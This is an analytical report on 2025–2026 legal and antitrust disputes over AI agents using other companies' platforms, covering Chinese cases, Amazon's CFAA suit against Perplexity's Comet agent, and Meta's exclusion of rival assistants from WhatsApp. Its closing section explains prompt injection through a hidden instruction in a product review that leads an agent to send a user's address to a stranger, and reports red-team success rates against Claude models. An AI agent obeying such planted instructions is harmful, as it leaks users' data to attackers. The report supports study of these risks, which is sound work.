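The Supreme People's Court has since highlighted a case about automated tapping without any AI. 第一财经's *惩治利用AI引流等新型不正当竞争，最高法发典型案例* (2026) describes a company that sold couriers a device for grabbing delivery orders faster than a person could by hand. A court in Guangzhou ordered the company to pay 3 million yuan. The couriers had chosen to use the device on their own accounts, but their consent was no defence. However, they were also taking orders away from other couriers. Unlike an agent that books a table on a quiet evening, one that snaps up concert tickets might harm other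 people in this way.

Many Chinese legal scholars would let agents in more freely. At a Fudan University seminar reported by 宁 (2026) in *你的AI助手要被App挡在门外？*, speakers broadly agreed that apps shouldn't demand a second consent for most everyday tasks, although payments may justify an extra check. Zhai Wei of East China University of Political Science and Law suggested that a dominant platform might be breaking the Anti-Monopoly Law if it refuses agents without good reason. The lawyer Jiang Guoqiang pointed out that dominance is hard to prove in China, and thought the EU's approach of placing duties on designated platforms was worth borrowing.

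Regulators have so far dealt with the phone and its AI model. In July the cyberspace regulator published registrations of on-device AI services from seven phone makers, including nubia, according to 界面新闻's *商业头条No.133｜AI手机大幕开启* (2026). The industry ministry licensed the NaviX Ultra for sale on 1 September. Neither step gave the assistant the right to access other companies' apps. Fang Yu, of an Internet Society of China committee on data security, recommends starting with official guidance, model cases and self-regulation, then adding binding rules once the industry broadly agrees, according to 杨's *美国法院撤销智能体访问禁令 或为代理式AI创新松绑* (2026).

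That could take a long time, since the companies that would have to agree are blocking each other. ByteDance might not want a strict duty to admit agents either, because it would also have to let Tencent's and Alibaba's agents into Douyin, its Chinese version of TikTok, which has a large shopping business.

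## Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity's shopping agent

Tencent and Alibaba kept ByteDance's agent out of their apps by refusing logins from the phone it came with, but Amazon tried and failed to block the shopping agent in Perplexity's Comet browser. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under American hacking law. It won an injunction in March 2026 but lost it in August, when an appeals court held that the customer, not Perplexity, enters Amazon's computers when the agent shops. The ruling removes one way of punishing agent providers that ignore a refusal, but it doesn't oblige Amazon to admit agents. Amazon has since turned to its contract with customers.

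### How Comet shopped on Amazon

Perplexity is an AI company best known for its search engine. Its Comet browser runs on the user's own computer and works like any other browser, apart from an optional agent called the Assistant. Suppose a user asks the Assistant to find a kettle on Amazon. The law firm Wilson Sonsini breaks the process down roughly as follows:

1. The browser requests a page from Amazon's server and displays it, as it would if the user had typed the address.
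2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, along with the user's instructions.
3. Perplexity's servers work out the next step, such as clicking on a search result, and send an instruction back.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which then requests the next page from Amazon.

On this account, Amazon's servers communicate only with the user's browser. The court took the clearest version of the account from *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection* (2026), which EFF, a digital rights group, filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judges found the account consistent with how both companies described their systems.

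Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use the store. Browsers normally send a short label with each request, called the user-agent string, that identifies the software. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognise the Assistant and block it. Amazon therefore couldn't easily tell the Assistant's orders from the customer's own.

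Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba accused Perplexity of having "persistently refused to operate transparently" and of intruding covertly into Amazon's websites in a letter of 31 October 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025). Perplexity called Amazon's demands bullying.

Amazon's complaint about transparency seems fair, since a shop has good reasons to want to know whether a person or a program is using an account. But Amazon had already said it would refuse the agent, so Perplexity would have lost access if it had identified the Assistant. Better technical standards for identifying agents wouldn't remove that incentive to hide them.

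### The injunction that never took effect

Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) summarises Amazon's allegations: Comet's agent logged in to customers' accounts, made machine-generated requests that resembled ordinary browsing, and sent private account information to Perplexity's servers. Perplexity had also carried on after several demands to stop.

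Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law of 1986 against hacking, and on a similar Californian law. The CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, but it also lets victims sue. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* lists what a company in Amazon's position has to show. The defendant must have:

1. intentionally accessed a computer
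2. without authorisation, or beyond the access it was authorised to have
3. and thereby obtained information
4. from a protected computer, which in practice includes almost any computer connected to the internet
5. causing a total loss of at least $5,000 within one year.

Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026, mainly because of the second element. MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban* reports that she found "strong evidence" that Perplexity entered password-protected accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. She thought it was a close question. Her order covered the parts of the store that require customers to log in.

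The injunction was due to take effect on 17 March, but Amazon was never able to enforce it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, put it on hold before that date, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

### Who "accessed" Amazon's computers?

Three judges heard the appeal in June and vacated the injunction on 4 August. Chesney had focused on whether Amazon authorised the access, but the appeals judges focused on the first element, access itself, and concluded that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers.

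In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court defined access as entering a computer system or a particular part of it. The appeals judges first considered whether Perplexity's computers entered Amazon's. Perplexity's computers didn't, because every request to Amazon came from the user's browser.

Amazon replied in December 2025 that the agent exists on Perplexity's system and sends and receives the traffic, even if it passes through the user's computer (MLex, *Amazon files reply supporting injunction in US case against Perplexity AI*, 2025). The judges therefore also had to decide whether Perplexity entered Amazon's computers through the Assistant.

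They held that it did not. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) quotes the central passage: however advanced the Assistant is, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The user accesses Amazon with the tool's help, and Perplexity did not gain entry merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

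The point about tools isn't enough to decide the case. A hacker who uses a program to break into a bank has still broken in, even though the program isn't a person. The ruling depends on whose tool the Assistant is. The user decides to buy, say, a kettle and starts the task, while Perplexity's servers choose each click. The judges gave more weight to the user's part, which seems reasonable for a short errand the user requested but would be less convincing for an agent that decided by itself to go shopping.

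They supported their reading with the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguities in a criminal statute in favour of the accused. The rule also applies to civil claims under the CFAA, because the same words define both the crime and the claim. If Perplexity was accessing Amazon illegally, its users might be helping it commit a crime by asking its agent to shop there. John Hinderaker, one of the three judges, also noted that Congress hadn't designed the 1986 law for AI agents.

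The claim under California law failed for the same reason. That law defines access more broadly, but the judges held that it still applies only to the person who accesses the computer or causes the access.

### Why an earlier Facebook case didn't help Amazon

Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power Ventures ran a site that brought together people's accounts on several social networks. With its users' consent, it had promotional messages sent on Facebook, and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The court held it liable. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that a platform can revoke an outside company's access even if the users have agreed to it.

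Like Facebook in the earlier Power Ventures case, Amazon had sent a letter and tried to block Perplexity, which also relied on its users' consent. But the judges found two differences between the cases. First, Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook without passing through a user's machine. Second, the earlier court had mostly discussed authorisation and assumed, without much analysis, that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's servers.

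A later district court case, *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), was closer on the facts. A browser extension collected data that Meta had already sent to the user's computer, and the court declined to treat this as access to Meta's servers. Comet's Assistant does much more, since it also clicks and places orders. But Perplexity, like BrandTotal, didn't communicate with the platform directly. In its analysis, Ropes & Gray treats this as the decisive fact.

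The judges were entitled to draw this distinction because a court doesn't decide a point by assuming it. They also left *Power Ventures* in force, so if a provider's own computers contact a website, the website can still withdraw permission by letter, regardless of what the users want.

### Amazon's claims of harm

To get a preliminary injunction, a company must show that it will probably win and that it is likely to suffer harm that money couldn't repair later. The court also weighs the effects on the other side and on the public. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product for a customer, and that it created cybersecurity risks. According to Cooley, the judges found the evidence about prices and products comparatively weak and abstract, and the security concerns unconvincing.

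The argument about prices is odd for Amazon to make, because a customer who overpays bears the loss and can stop using Comet. Amazon may lose some goodwill if the customer blames Amazon, but it would need evidence that this happens.

The judges thought an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). They based this judgment on the evidence Amazon had presented by March, so better evidence of an actual security failure could still change it.

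### What the court did not decide

The judges ruled only on Amazon's likelihood of success under the two hacking statutes, and wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the judges didn't decide whether Perplexity had authorisation or whether Amazon's losses were large enough, because the claim had already failed on access. They also left open whether a developer with more control over its agent might itself count as accessing a website.

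HaystackID adds that the judges did not rule on a separate fraud provision of the CFAA, which Amazon had not pursued on appeal. That provision also requires access, so Amazon would probably face the same obstacle. Contract and tort claims are more promising. The judges stated in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access to its site through its terms of service.

### The same kettle, bought by a cloud agent

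The ruling matters most to providers whose agents run on the user's device. Many other agents, called cloud agents, run in a browser on the provider's computers, so they can keep working after the user closes the laptop. Suppose two customers ask agents to buy the same $40 kettle through their Amazon accounts, one using Comet, which runs on the customer's device, and the other using a cloud agent.

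| | Comet on the customer's laptop | Cloud agent |
|---|---|---|
| Where the browser runs | On the laptop | On the provider's server |
| How the agent gets into the account | The customer is already logged in to Amazon in the browser | The customer logs in through the remote browser or stores login details with the provider |
| What sends the order to Amazon | The laptop | The provider's server |
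| What the provider's servers receive | Screenshots and the customer's instructions | Amazon's pages themselves |
| Who "accesses" Amazon under the CFAA | The customer, according to the Ninth Circuit | Undecided, but possibly the provider |

In the second case, the provider's computer connects directly to Amazon's. If a court holds that this is access by the provider, it must then decide whether the access was authorised, and *Power Ventures* favours Amazon on that question. A letter like Kaba's might then be enough to make the next purchase unlawful, even though the customer asked for it. The $5,000 loss requirement wouldn't be much of an obstacle, because a company can count the cost of investigating and responding to the access, and one engineer's time can soon exceed that amount.

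The cloud provider would still have a defence, because the customer started the task and the agent is not a person, whether it runs in a data centre or on a laptop. Eric Goldman, who commented on McCarthy's article, recalls the *Cablevision* case, about a service that recorded television programmes on the company's own machines. The court held that the customers made the copies, because they pressed the button. That was a copyright case, so it offers the cloud provider only an analogy.

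The two purchases are identical to the customers and to the warehouse that packs the kettles. Under a law against breaking into computers, a court has to identify who went in, so it makes some sense to consider where the browser is located. But the location has little to do with whether an agent is safe or whether Amazon has a good reason to refuse it. Comet's users don't necessarily keep more of their data private either, because they send Perplexity pictures of their account pages.

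Wilson Sonsini advises agent providers to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents use. Gemini's screen automation on Android already works much like Comet, with the target app running on the user's own phone. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, an American app developer would probably struggle to sue Google for hacking over this feature.

### Back to the district court

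Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 August to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents". Its two legal grounds, according to MLex (2026), were that the judges had failed to defer to Chesney's findings of fact and had refused to apply an earlier Ninth Circuit decision.

The Software & Information Industry Association supported the request. According to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026), it argued that the judges overlooked evidence of how much control Perplexity has over the Assistant, and that companies no longer know when they are legally responsible for what their agents do. The association is right about the uncertainty, but the judges could hardly have removed it without making the kind of general rule for AI agents that they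 wanted to avoid.

On 10 September, the appeals court again rejected Amazon's bid to block Perplexity (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court. According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what its own servers showed, and now relies on contract law.

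The accusation matters a great deal if the disputed statement is that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, because the August ruling relies on that description of the technology. If Amazon disproves it, Perplexity would be in a position much closer to that of the cloud agent in the example, and to that of Power Ventures.

### From hacking law to terms of service

A contract claim does not depend on who accesses Amazon's computers. Amazon's customers accept its Conditions of Use when they open an account, and Amazon says that those conditions forbid unauthorised AI agents. A customer who uses one anyway breaks the contract. Amazon could warn the customer, close the account or, in theory, sue, though suing customers over ordinary purchases would be terrible publicity.

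Amazon would need more than the customer's contract to hold Perplexity liable, because Perplexity isn't a party to it. Amazon could try to show that Perplexity accepted the conditions itself, for example when its staff opened accounts to test Comet. Or it could argue that Perplexity knowingly caused customers to break their agreements, a claim called tortious interference.

An older dispute suggests that such claims can succeed where claims under hacking law fail. The data company hiQ collected information from public LinkedIn profiles, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that this wasn't access without authorisation under the CFAA. Later that year, the district court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ. Goldman also mentions a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster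 won on several legal theories against RMG, a software company. Ticket brokers apparently ran RMG's software themselves to buy up tickets.

Goldman finds this question difficult. If every website can create a legal barrier in its terms, people may unknowingly break contracts whenever they use a new tool. But Amazon stated its wishes clearly, and website owners need some power to turn away hostile software, though they will also claim more of it than they need.

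Sheridan and colleagues advise retailers to ban automated agents explicitly in their terms, make customers' consent conspicuous and keep evidence of attempts to get around their blocks. eBay had already added such a ban to its user agreement, which since February 2026 has barred "buy-for-me agents" and other bots that place orders without human review, unless eBay gives permission beforehand. This exception makes the ban a licensing system in which eBay can choose which agents to allow.

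Other retailers have begun by licensing access to agents. Etsy, for example, agreed with OpenAI in 2025 to let American users buy from its sellers inside ChatGPT. Under such an agreement, the retailer knows which agent is ordering and can negotiate what information the agent gets and who handles the payment. A small agent provider may never get such a deal, in which case its users can use the agent only at retailers that haven't banned it.

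### Amazon blocks Meta's agent

Amazon applied its terms to a much larger company than Perplexity on 20 September 2026, when it blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a message that unauthorised agents violate the Conditions of Use. Amazon had first asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse, but Meta declined. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well.

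*Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes Amazon's concerns as security, privacy and transparency. According to Constantin, Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Amazon also complains that agents bypass the personalised recommendations on its pages. This is more a commercial objection than a security one, and Amazon also earns advertising revenue from those pages.

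Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because it uses them from secure storage without seeing them. Both statements could be true, since Meta may store a password that it never passes to its AI model. The arrangement also suggests that Muse runs at least partly on Meta's computers. If those computers contact Amazon directly, Amazon may have a stronger hacking claim against Meta than it had against Perplexity.

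### Amazon's own shopping agents

Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, which competes with the agents Amazon excludes. It has since combined Rufus with its voice assistant, Alexa. Mealey's *Amazon, Perplexity Wage Battle Over Importance Of Agentic AI Shopping Bots* notes that Amazon told the judge its shopping agent differs from Perplexity's. Amazon needs nobody else's permission to run an agent in its own store.

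That defence is weaker for Buy for Me, which Amazon began testing in April 2025. When Amazon doesn't sell a product itself, Buy for Me can order it from another shop's website without the customer leaving Amazon's app. An Amazon spokesperson said of Muse that such services should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". In January 2026, however, several small retailers complained that Amazon had included their products in Buy for Me without asking. Amazon replied that any shop could opt out by email.

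## Meta's exclusion of rival assistants from WhatsApp

Meta shut other companies' assistants out of WhatsApp before Amazon blocked Meta's Muse agent in September 2026. The company changed WhatsApp's business terms on 15 October 2025 to require ChatGPT and similar products to leave by January, while its own assistant, Meta AI, stayed. Competition authorities in Italy, Brazil, the EU and Türkiye have since ordered Meta to let rivals back in while they investigate. These orders stop Meta from using its terms to exclude rivals in those places, as Amazon still can to block agents.

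### An assistant as a WhatsApp contact

The WhatsApp for Business API lets a company connect its systems to WhatsApp so its staff or software can answer customers there. Airlines and shops use it for bookings and order updates.

AI companies used the same interface to offer their assistants as WhatsApp contacts. For example, a user could ask ChatGPT to translate a letter by messaging its number. The assistant didn't operate WhatsApp or read the user's other chats. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, named Perplexity, Luzia and Poke as other examples in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026).

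According to Meta's *Pricing on the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026), a business can send free-form replies only within 24 hours of the user's last message. It can send template messages at any time, but normally pays for them. Nearly everything an assistant writes is a free-form reply, and these cost nothing before the ban. An agent that finished a task two days after the user's last message would have needed a template message to report back.

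The new terms, quoted in PPC Land's *EU accuses Meta of using fees to keep AI rivals off WhatsApp*, barred AI providers from the API when AI was the "primary rather than incidental or ancillary functionality" on offer. Customer support remained allowed, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. An airline could therefore keep a support bot built on an OpenAI model, but OpenAI couldn't offer ChatGPT through the API. The ban applied to new providers immediately and to existing ones from 15 January 2026.

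### From a ban to a fee

Italy's competition authority acted first. It had opened a case in July 2025 because Meta had added Meta AI to WhatsApp without users asking for it, which might unfairly steer WhatsApp's customers to Meta's assistant. On 25 November it added the new business terms to the case, and in December it ordered Meta to suspend them in Italy. Meta complied but began charging AI providers there on 16 February 2026. Digital Watch's *Italy becomes test case for WhatsApp AI chatbot monetisation* gives the price as about €0.057 per AI-generated reply.

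The European Commission opened its own investigation on 4 December 2025. The News International's *EU orders Meta to allow free WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026) lists The Interaction Company of California, which makes Poke, and the French start-up Agentik among the companies that had complained. On 9 February 2026 the Commission sent Meta a statement of objections, which formally set out its preliminary case, and announced that it intended to impose interim measures. The proceedings covered the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), except Italy.

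Meta replied on 2 March and two days later offered paid access for 12 months. According to Dataconomy, the fee ranged from €0.0490 to €0.1323 per free-form message, depending on the country. If a user asked ten questions a day and got one message in reply to each, the provider would owe Meta between €14.70 and €39.69 a month for that user, on top of the cost of running the AI model. The provider would pay more if its assistant split answers into several messages.

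The Commission sent supplementary objections on 15 April, which said the fee had the same effect as the ban and extended the case to Italy. Ribera said in June that this was because competitors couldn't sustain the fee economically. Chan (2026) noted in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* that she gave no further details.

Meta's own prices support her argument. In March, Meta was charging AI companies for free-form replies that other businesses, such as airlines, could still send for free. In Brazil, it set the AI fee at $0.0625 per message, the same rate as for marketing messages. Its later pricing page estimates the cost of delivering an ordinary reply there at $0.0068, about a ninth as much. Since July 2026, Meta has also sold businesses its own AI agent for roughly 4 to 5 US cents per message, including AI processing and delivery. Even the lowest European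 fee for rivals, about 6 US cents, was higher and covered only delivery.

These comparisons don't prove that every rival would have left. A company with paying subscribers might have absorbed the fee or limited the number of replies. But a start-up with a free assistant would have lost more money the more people used it. Meta AI didn't have to pay such a fee to an outside company.

### What the Commission had to show

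Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits companies from abusing a dominant position. Being dominant isn't illegal in itself. Investigations often take years, so Article 8 of Regulation 1/2003 lets the Commission impose interim measures if it finds an infringement at first sight and there is an urgent need to act because of a risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition.

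The Commission concluded on 9 June 2026 that Meta's conduct met both. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) sets out three findings, all of them provisional:

- **Dominance.** Meta has dominated the market for consumer communication apps in the EEA since at least January 2023, mainly through WhatsApp. The law firm Steptoe explains that this rests on WhatsApp's many users and on network effects: people stay because the people they write to are there.
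- **Abuse.** Meta refused access to an infrastructure that it had developed for other companies and previously opened to them. The fee continued that refusal by other means.
- **Urgency.** The market for AI assistants is at a stage when small companies can still challenge large ones, and Meta's policy could damage it before the investigation ends.

The order gave Meta five working days to restore the terms that applied before 15 October 2025, including free access. It lasts until the Commission decides the case, or until June 2029 at the latest. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its yearly turnover and add daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

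This was the second time the Commission had used the power since the current regulation took effect in 2004. In 2019 it ordered the chipmaker Broadcom to stop applying exclusivity clauses in contracts with six major customers. Steptoe points out that the Broadcom decision extended urgency to cover harm that builds up gradually. The Meta decision depends on that extension, because any harm to AI companies from losing access to WhatsApp would build up over time.

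Urgency looks like the easiest of the three findings to challenge. ChatGPT became popular mainly through its own website and app, so it's hard to argue that losing WhatsApp would drive OpenAI out of the market. The case for urgency is stronger for Luzia and Poke. The Italian authority also called the opportunities for training AI models "unrepeatable". If assistants improve by learning from their users, a company that loses two years of users can't easily catch up, even if it eventually wins the case.

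### The Android Auto judgment

EU law has traditionally made it difficult to force a dominant company to deal with its rivals. In *Bronner* (1998), an Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger competitor's home delivery network. The Court of Justice held that a refusal could be abusive only if, among other things, access was indispensable, meaning it had no actual or potential substitute. The rule protects companies' incentive to build things for themselves.

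The Court limited this rule in February 2025 in *Alphabet and Others*, the Android Auto case. Android Auto shows apps from a phone on a car's display. Enel X, an Italian energy company, had an app for finding and booking charging points for electric cars, and asked Google to make it work with Android Auto. Google refused, saying that only media and messaging apps were then compatible, and later cited security and the resources needed to create a template for a new kind of app. Italy's competition authority fined Google about €102 million, and an Italian court hearing Google's challenge referred the legal questions to the Court of Justice.

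The Court held that when a dominant company hasn't built its platform solely for its own business, refusing access to another company's app can be an abuse even if access isn't indispensable. It is enough that the platform makes the app more attractive to consumers and that the refusal can harm competition. The Court added that an app's continued success without access doesn't by itself show that the refusal was harmless.

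A dominant company can still justify a refusal by showing that access would compromise the integrity of the platform or the security of its use, or that other technical reasons make access impossible. The lack of a suitable template is not enough by itself. If the company can create one, it must do so within a reasonable time, and it may charge a fair and proportionate fee that reflects the cost and leaves it an appropriate benefit. Security is therefore a separate ground for refusal here, whereas the Commission had rejected it as one when it applied the DMA to Apple.

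Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures in its Abuse of Dominance* applies the judgment to WhatsApp. It argues that Meta clearly met the test in paragraph 47 by building its business interface "with a view to enabling third-party undertakings to use it". That seems right, since a business interface is only useful if other businesses use it. The Commission's case is even simpler than Enel X's in one respect, because the assistants had already been running on WhatsApp, whereas Enel X wanted Google to build something new.

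Steptoe likewise says that withdrawing access is easier to condemn than refusing it from the start, but it expects the final decision to depend on whether the API is "genuinely indispensable" for rival assistants. After *Android Auto*, the Commission probably doesn't have to prove indispensability, though it will still have to show, to the full standard of proof, that the exclusion could harm competition.

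The judgment may also discourage some dominant companies from opening their interfaces, which would leave small AI companies without access. *Bronner* protects a dominant company that keeps an interface to itself, but a company that opens one may be unable to close it again.

### System load and free use

Meta has defended the ban partly on technical grounds. According to PPC Land's *Brazil blocks Meta's WhatsApp AI chatbot ban in surprise move*, Meta told the Brazilian authority in December 2025 that general-purpose assistants sent far more messages than ordinary customer service, on an interface not designed for them, and had caused system failures at least three times. Meta also said that AI companies were "free-riding" on its infrastructure and didn't need WhatsApp to compete.

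According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected the technical justification and the arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that the fee had restored meaningful access. Three failures are a real problem, but Meta could limit how many messages each provider sends, or charge for the extra capacity. The fee it chose doesn't look like a charge for capacity, because it varied by country, and a reply to a user in Germany presumably puts about the same load on Meta's servers as a reply to one in Portugal.

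The claim that Meta built the API for other uses resembles Google's first answer to Enel X, which was that Android Auto was for media and messaging apps. That answer didn't settle the matter for Google, and Meta's position is weaker because the assistants had already worked on WhatsApp.

After the June order, Meta complained that the Commission was letting "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid product for free, subsidised by European businesses. This was misleading at the time, because Meta charged for templates such as adverts, so a European shop that only answered its customers also paid nothing.

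The complaint has had more force since 1 October 2026, when Meta began to charge ordinary businesses for free-form replies after the first 1,000 a month from each phone number, while AI providers in the EEA still pay nothing. A busy French retailer may therefore pay for replies that OpenAI can send for free. Meta caused this difference by changing its prices, but the order prevents it from charging AI providers the same way.

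Meta is probably entitled to some payment in the long run. *Android Auto* allows a platform to charge a fair contribution, and the interim order requires free access only because access was free before the dispute. A fee with a generous free allowance, at the price other businesses pay, would address the complaint about OpenAI and spare most start-ups from paying. Meta's March fee, by contrast, applied to every reply, regardless of the company's size.

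### Why the Commission didn't use the DMA

WhatsApp is a designated service under the DMA, which has its own interim measures in Article 24. The Commission can use them only if a gatekeeper seems to have broken one of the law's listed duties. According to Steptoe, none of these duties applied. Article 7 helps only rival messaging services, and Meta opened WhatsApp to two of them, BirdyChat and Haiket, in November 2025. The duties on operating systems don't cover WhatsApp's interface for businesses either.

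Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*, an analysis by another law firm, suggests that the seriousness and urgency of the case may explain the choice. Steptoe's explanation is more convincing, because if Meta had broken a duty under the DMA, that law would also have allowed urgent action.

Article 102 doesn't limit abuse to a fixed list of practices, so the Commission could apply it to a policy that the DMA's drafters hadn't foreseen, but it has to prove an abuse. The order is also narrower than the Android decision. It lets rivals return as contacts in WhatsApp but doesn't give them the prominence of Meta AI, which Meta has built into the app. The part of the Italian case about that integration is better suited to addressing that difference in prominence.

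### Where rival assistants can use WhatsApp now

Meta had stopped charging in the EEA before the order. It held a hearing with the Commission on 5 May and then offered a free month, as Hancock (2026), in *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*, reported. Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) confirms that access there has been free since 13 May. In the version of 15 October, Meta still permits general-purpose assistants only where the law requires it to, and lists these places:

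| Users in | First interim order | Meta's fee per reply | Position on 15 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | December 2025, by the Italian authority | About €0.057 from 16 February | Free since 13 May |
| Other EEA countries | 9 June 2026, by the Commission | €0.0490 to €0.1323 from 11 March | Free since 13 May |
| Brazil | 12 January 2026 | $0.0625 from 11 March | Still charged |
| Türkiye | 14 May 2026 | None | Open and free since 15 October |

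The rule that applies depends on the country of the user's phone number, so a rival assistant may answer someone with an Irish number but not someone with a British one.

Brazil's competition authority, CADE, opened its case after complaints from the makers of Luzia and a similar assistant, Zapia. Its tribunal unanimously upheld the January order on 4 March, and Meta then announced the fee. CADE held that restoring competition meant letting the chatbots operate without additional charges, as they had before. It also upheld a daily fine, which PPC Land says was set at 250,000 reais in January. Baumert (2026) reported in April, in *Meta's chatbot pricing solution fails Brazil CADE's test*, that CADE did not regard pricing as compliance. Meta's page still lists Brazil as a country where it charges, without explaining why.

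The Turkish order already covered this tactic. Meta's conditions for access must not create economic obstacles for rival assistants, according to News Times' *Meta faces Turkish competition probe over AI practices* (2026). This may be why Meta opened WhatsApp in Turkey without a fee.

Meta challenged the EU order before the General Court in August 2026, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. The Commission published the full decision on 20 October, and no ruling had been reported by early December. Like Google's challenge to the Android decision, the appeal doesn't suspend the order by itself, but the court can suspend it, as it did with interim measures that the Commission imposed in 2001 on IMS Health, a supplier of pharmaceutical sales data. The court suspended those measures within months because it seriously doubted the legal case and didn't consider the harm irreparable, and the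 Commission eventually withdrew them. If the court took the same view of Meta's case, Meta could bring back the fee or the ban while the main investigation continued.

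## Security reasons for keeping agents out

Apple, Google, Amazon and several Chinese banks have all cited security when restricting other companies' agents, but they don't always mean the same danger. Suppose a woman asks an agent to reorder contact lenses in her optician's app. At least four things could go wrong:

- Someone has hidden instructions in a product review, and the agent follows them and sends her saved address to a stranger. This is prompt injection.
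- The "assistant" is really spyware, and its maker wanted access to her phone all along.
- The agent is honest and nobody attacks it, but it orders the wrong strength.
- While looking for her prescription, the agent opens a message in which her sister describes an illness, and uploads it to the agent provider's servers.

No company can see and stop all of these alone:

| Risk | Who can notice it | Who can stop it |
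|---|---|---|
| Hijacked agent | The agent provider, which can inspect what the agent read and did; the optician may see only an ordinary request | The agent provider, through training and filters; the system owner or browser maker, by limiting what the agent can reach; the optician, by asking the customer to confirm |
| Malicious app | The system owner, which can compare an app's behaviour across many phones | The system owner or an app store, by refusing or removing the app |
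| Honest mistake | The customer, often only afterwards; the optician, if the order looks unusual | The agent provider; the optician, through limits and confirmations |
| Exposure of other people's data | The agent provider; the sister can't see it at all | The agent provider, by collecting less; the system owner and app developers, by hiding sensitive screens |

Kleidermacher and Liderman want Google and phone manufacturers to approve agents because those companies have the "comprehensive threat intelligence, system-level telemetry, and direct accountability" to protect users. This is a good argument for protecting users from spyware, but a poor one for preventing mistakes such as an agent ordering the wrong lenses, since Google doesn't know the user's prescription.

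### How often hidden instructions work

An AI model receives both the user's request and the contents of a page, and it can treat something on the page as an instruction. Attacks that exploit this are called prompt injection, and nobody has a complete remedy for them. Apple quotes a December 2025 post in which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said there was "a good chance prompt injection will never be properly mitigated". OpenAI admitted much the same that month, according to The Decoder.

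Testers measure the risk by planting malicious instructions in material that an agent reads and counting how often the agent follows them. In late 2025 the security firm Gray Swan tried very strong attacks on Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100.

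If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, 100 attempts would have produced at least one success more than 99% of the time. The actual rate was lower, so part of the model's resistance held no matter how often attackers tried. But repeated attempts still helped attackers a lot, and planting more hidden text takes very little effort.

Anthropic also publishes results in its system cards, the safety reports it releases with new models. The table below combines figures from the Claude Opus 5 card with others that The Decoder and VentureBeat took from Anthropic's cards. Each figure is the share of attacks that succeeded or, for 200 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded.

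| Model (2026) | What the agent was using | Without extra safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A graphical interface, 1 attempt | 17.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A graphical interface, 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | A browser | 31.5% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A browser | 29.7% | – |
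| Claude Opus 5 | A browser | 3.70% | 0% across 129 scenarios |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | A browser | 0.93% | – |
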